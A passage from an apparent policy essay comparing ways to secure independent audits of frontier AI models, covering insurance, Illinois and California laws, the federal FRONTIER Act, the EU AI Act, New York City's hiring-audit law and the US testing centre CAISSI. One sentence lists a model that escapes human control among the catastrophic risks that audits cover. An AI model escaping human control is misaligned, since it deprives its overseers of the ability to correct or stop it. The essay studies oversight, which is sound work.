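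Insurers also need someone to tell them how dangerous a model is. According to Freedman and Hadfield, insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for evaluating catastrophic risks. This claim is convenient for people who want to create IVOs, but it is plausible. If it is true, insurance would give someone a reason to pay for good evaluators, but it could not replace those evaluators.

Even a well-informed insurer might keep its findings private. Publishing a flaw could invite lawsuits that the insurer would have to pay for, so it may prefer to have the developer fix the flaw quietly. That would help future users but leave other developers unaware of a problem they may share. To address this, a law could require insurers to report serious findings to a regulator.

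### What the laws require

American legislators have mostly chosen audits or licensed verifiers, and the company under review would usually still choose and pay its reviewer. The table lists the latest known status of each law or bill.

| Law or bill | Status | Is outside review compulsory? | Who chooses the reviewer | Required expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits begin in 2028 | Yes, every year | Developer | Experience using specialists in the safety of frontier models |
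| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026, criteria due by January 2028 | No | Company that wants the audit | "Sufficient technical expertise" |
| California AB 1405 | Became law September 2026, registration compulsory from 2029 | No, but it regulates audits for compliance with state law | Left to the company | All the skills that the particular audit needs |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | In House committees in September 2026 | Yes, for very large developers | Developer, from a licensed list | Technical |
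| EU AI Act | In force | Only if the European Commission decides to evaluate a model | Commission | Scientific or technical expertise in AI |

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires yearly audits of developers that earn over $500 million a year and train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Similar laws in California and New York don't require audits.

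The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits any payment that depends on the audit's result. An auditor can't own the developer's shares, but it can still hope to be hired again the next year. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a separate business deal, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would count.

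The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own published safety framework. Because the developer writes that framework, it decides much of what the auditor checks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control. A chatbot that recommended the wrong dose of a medicine for children would probably fall outside the audit.

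The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but it can remove trade secrets and information that might harm security. It generally must say what it removed and why. The attorney general also receives a redacted copy, which makes it harder to check whether the developer removed too much.

The audit report has to list the auditors, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, so outsiders could at least compare the auditors that different developers choose. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue.

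**California.** The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, although the AI Frontiers article reports that the bill failed. A state agency will designate qualified auditors as IVOs, but no company has to hire one. An IVO can accept a reasonable market fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. When choosing IVOs, the agency has to consider whether they are free from control by the companies they assess and whether they manage their conflicts of interest.

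Earlier versions of the bill would have had a state commission set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In August, legislators removed both the commission and the state's duty to develop those standards. California therefore licenses verifiers without setting the outcomes they should verify, although setting those outcomes was the government's main job in Hadfield's design.

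The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, complained that SB 813 requires no minimum experience, track record or accreditation for verifiers. The criticism is fair, because a weak verifier could gain credibility from the state's approval, though the group had other reasons to find fault, since it opposed the bill and preferred that companies assess their own systems. SB 813 also makes an audit relevant in court, so companies may want one to help fight lawsuits.

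The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It can also consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, but the law does not guarantee them seats.

California's AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029 these auditors will have to register, and members of the public will be able to report misconduct. Auditors can't evaluate systems they helped build, or assign an audit to anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit.

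An earlier version also prohibited auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law prohibits them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a favorable report and apply for a job soon afterward.

AB 1405 comes closest of the American laws to requiring a range of disciplines. The members of an audit team must collectively have the skills to do the audit, including any specialised expertise its subject needs. An audit of a health chatbot might therefore need a doctor or nurse, but the auditing firm first decides whether it does, and a regulator would have to challenge that decision if it disagreed.

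The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would combine licensed verifiers with stronger government powers. A senior official would license and oversee the IVOs, and violations of the bill's reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, explains that an IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. This is more useful than checking whether the developer has followed a framework that may be too weak.

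Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. This power would give an honest finding a better chance of changing what a developer does. But the bill would override state laws that impose new audit requirements on AI developers, possibly including the one in Illinois. LegiScan's page on the bill listed it as pending in House committees in early September.

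**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a serious risk. The panel's members must be independent of AI providers and have scientific or technical expertise in AI, and the Commission must ensure fair gender and geographic representation. The Act therefore requires some demographic diversity, but not a mix of disciplines.

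The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and it can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under the Act's timetable, it could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. The EU's voluntary code of practice also specifies when companies need independent assessments, as Koivula and Tlaie note, but companies that follow it find the assessors themselves.

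### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires some AI audits but does not choose the auditors. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias and publish a summary.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs do. An employer that says its managers make the final decision may not need an audit.

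Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, a common threshold below which a difference in selection rates suggests discrimination. The audits don't show whether these tools were fair or whether employers with worse results had decided that the law did not apply to them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Enforcement was also weak. City officials checked 32 companies and found one violation, but the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

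Illinois has avoided the biggest loophole, because a company's revenue and computing power determine whether it needs an audit. But the state still lets the company choose its auditor. New York's experience can't show how much that choice matters, because the city never appointed auditors itself. It also provides little evidence about diverse expertise, because the required audit mostly compared selection rates.

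### Government institutes

A government could also employ the reviewers itself. Stein and colleagues recommend this for the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. They think private auditors could test models from the outside and examine companies' security and management under public supervision. They favor this public role because the risks are severe, the information is sensitive, and developers' claims are expensive to check.

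A public body in a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety, according to a rough estimate based on the size of other regulators. In the nine cases studied, governments tended to be more involved where the risks were critical and a few companies dominated the market. These cases don't show that the governments' choices work best.

Government reviewers have no fee to lose, but they depend on politicians for their budgets and often their jobs. The American testing centre CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke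 anonymously.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, had described a more formal plan the month before. Three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

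Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. However, the centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If it published regularly, outsiders would be more likely to notice a change in its conclusions.

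The centre is also short of money and has no permanent head. Its director lost his job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A single company at the lower end of Koivula and Tlaie's scale would pay about the same amount into their fund.

A government can have a conflict of interest even if no company pays it. The Trump administration wants the United States to lead the world in AI, and a damaging report on an American model could undermine that goal. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration's focus on national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, politics affects which experts the government thinks it needs and what they can publish.

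Legislators could address some of these problems by giving the centre's director a fixed term, funding the centre for several years at a time, giving it a right of access to models and requiring it to publish its findings within a set period. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have established the centre in law and put it in charge of certifying IVOs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The executive could not then have abolished the centre on its own, but the private verifiers would have depended on the centre. An administration that wanted lenient reviews could have influenced which verifiers were certified.

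### The designs compared

The table compares these five designs with review by people the company chooses. Details within each design can vary, so the rows on verifiers and legal audits use the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law as examples.

| Design | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Who publishes | Required mix of expertise | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-chosen review | Company | Company or donors | Company or reviewer, depending on the contract | None | Yes: inspectors in other industries were often lenient |
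| Common fund | Fund | Companies, through the fund | Not specified | None beyond a record of red teaming | Yes: a similar system worked in Gujarat, with rechecks |
| Licensed verifiers | Company, from a government list | Company | Verifier reports to the government | None beyond technical skills | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Company, through premiums | Nobody has to | Insurer decides | None for frontier AI |
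| Audits required by law | Company | Company | Company, with redactions | None beyond frontier AI safety | Some: a narrower law in New York had little effect |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Government decides | Comparisons of industries, but no measured effect |

The common fund and the government institute take the most power away from the company, because the company chooses neither the reviewer nor the body that appoints the reviewer. With insurance, the company may still choose the insurer. The common fund has the strongest evidence, but central payment was only one of several changes in Gujarat, and a voluntary fund without the other changes might do much less.

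Legislators could combine the designs by requiring developers to pay into a fund, letting the fund assign licensed verifiers by lot, and having a government institute repeat a random sample of the tests. The verifiers would bring a range of specialists that a small institute could not employ, and the rechecks would give the verifiers a reason to be accurate. The fund could also require a doctor on some teams and a lawyer on others.

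Testing such a system on frontier AI would be difficult because there are so few developers. Illinois could address this by dividing each developer's audit into ten topics and choosing five at random. The developer's auditor would examine all ten, and a state-appointed auditor would repeat the chosen five without seeing the first results. Large differences between the two auditors' results would suggest that who appoints the auditor matters, especially if the company's auditor was usually more lenient.
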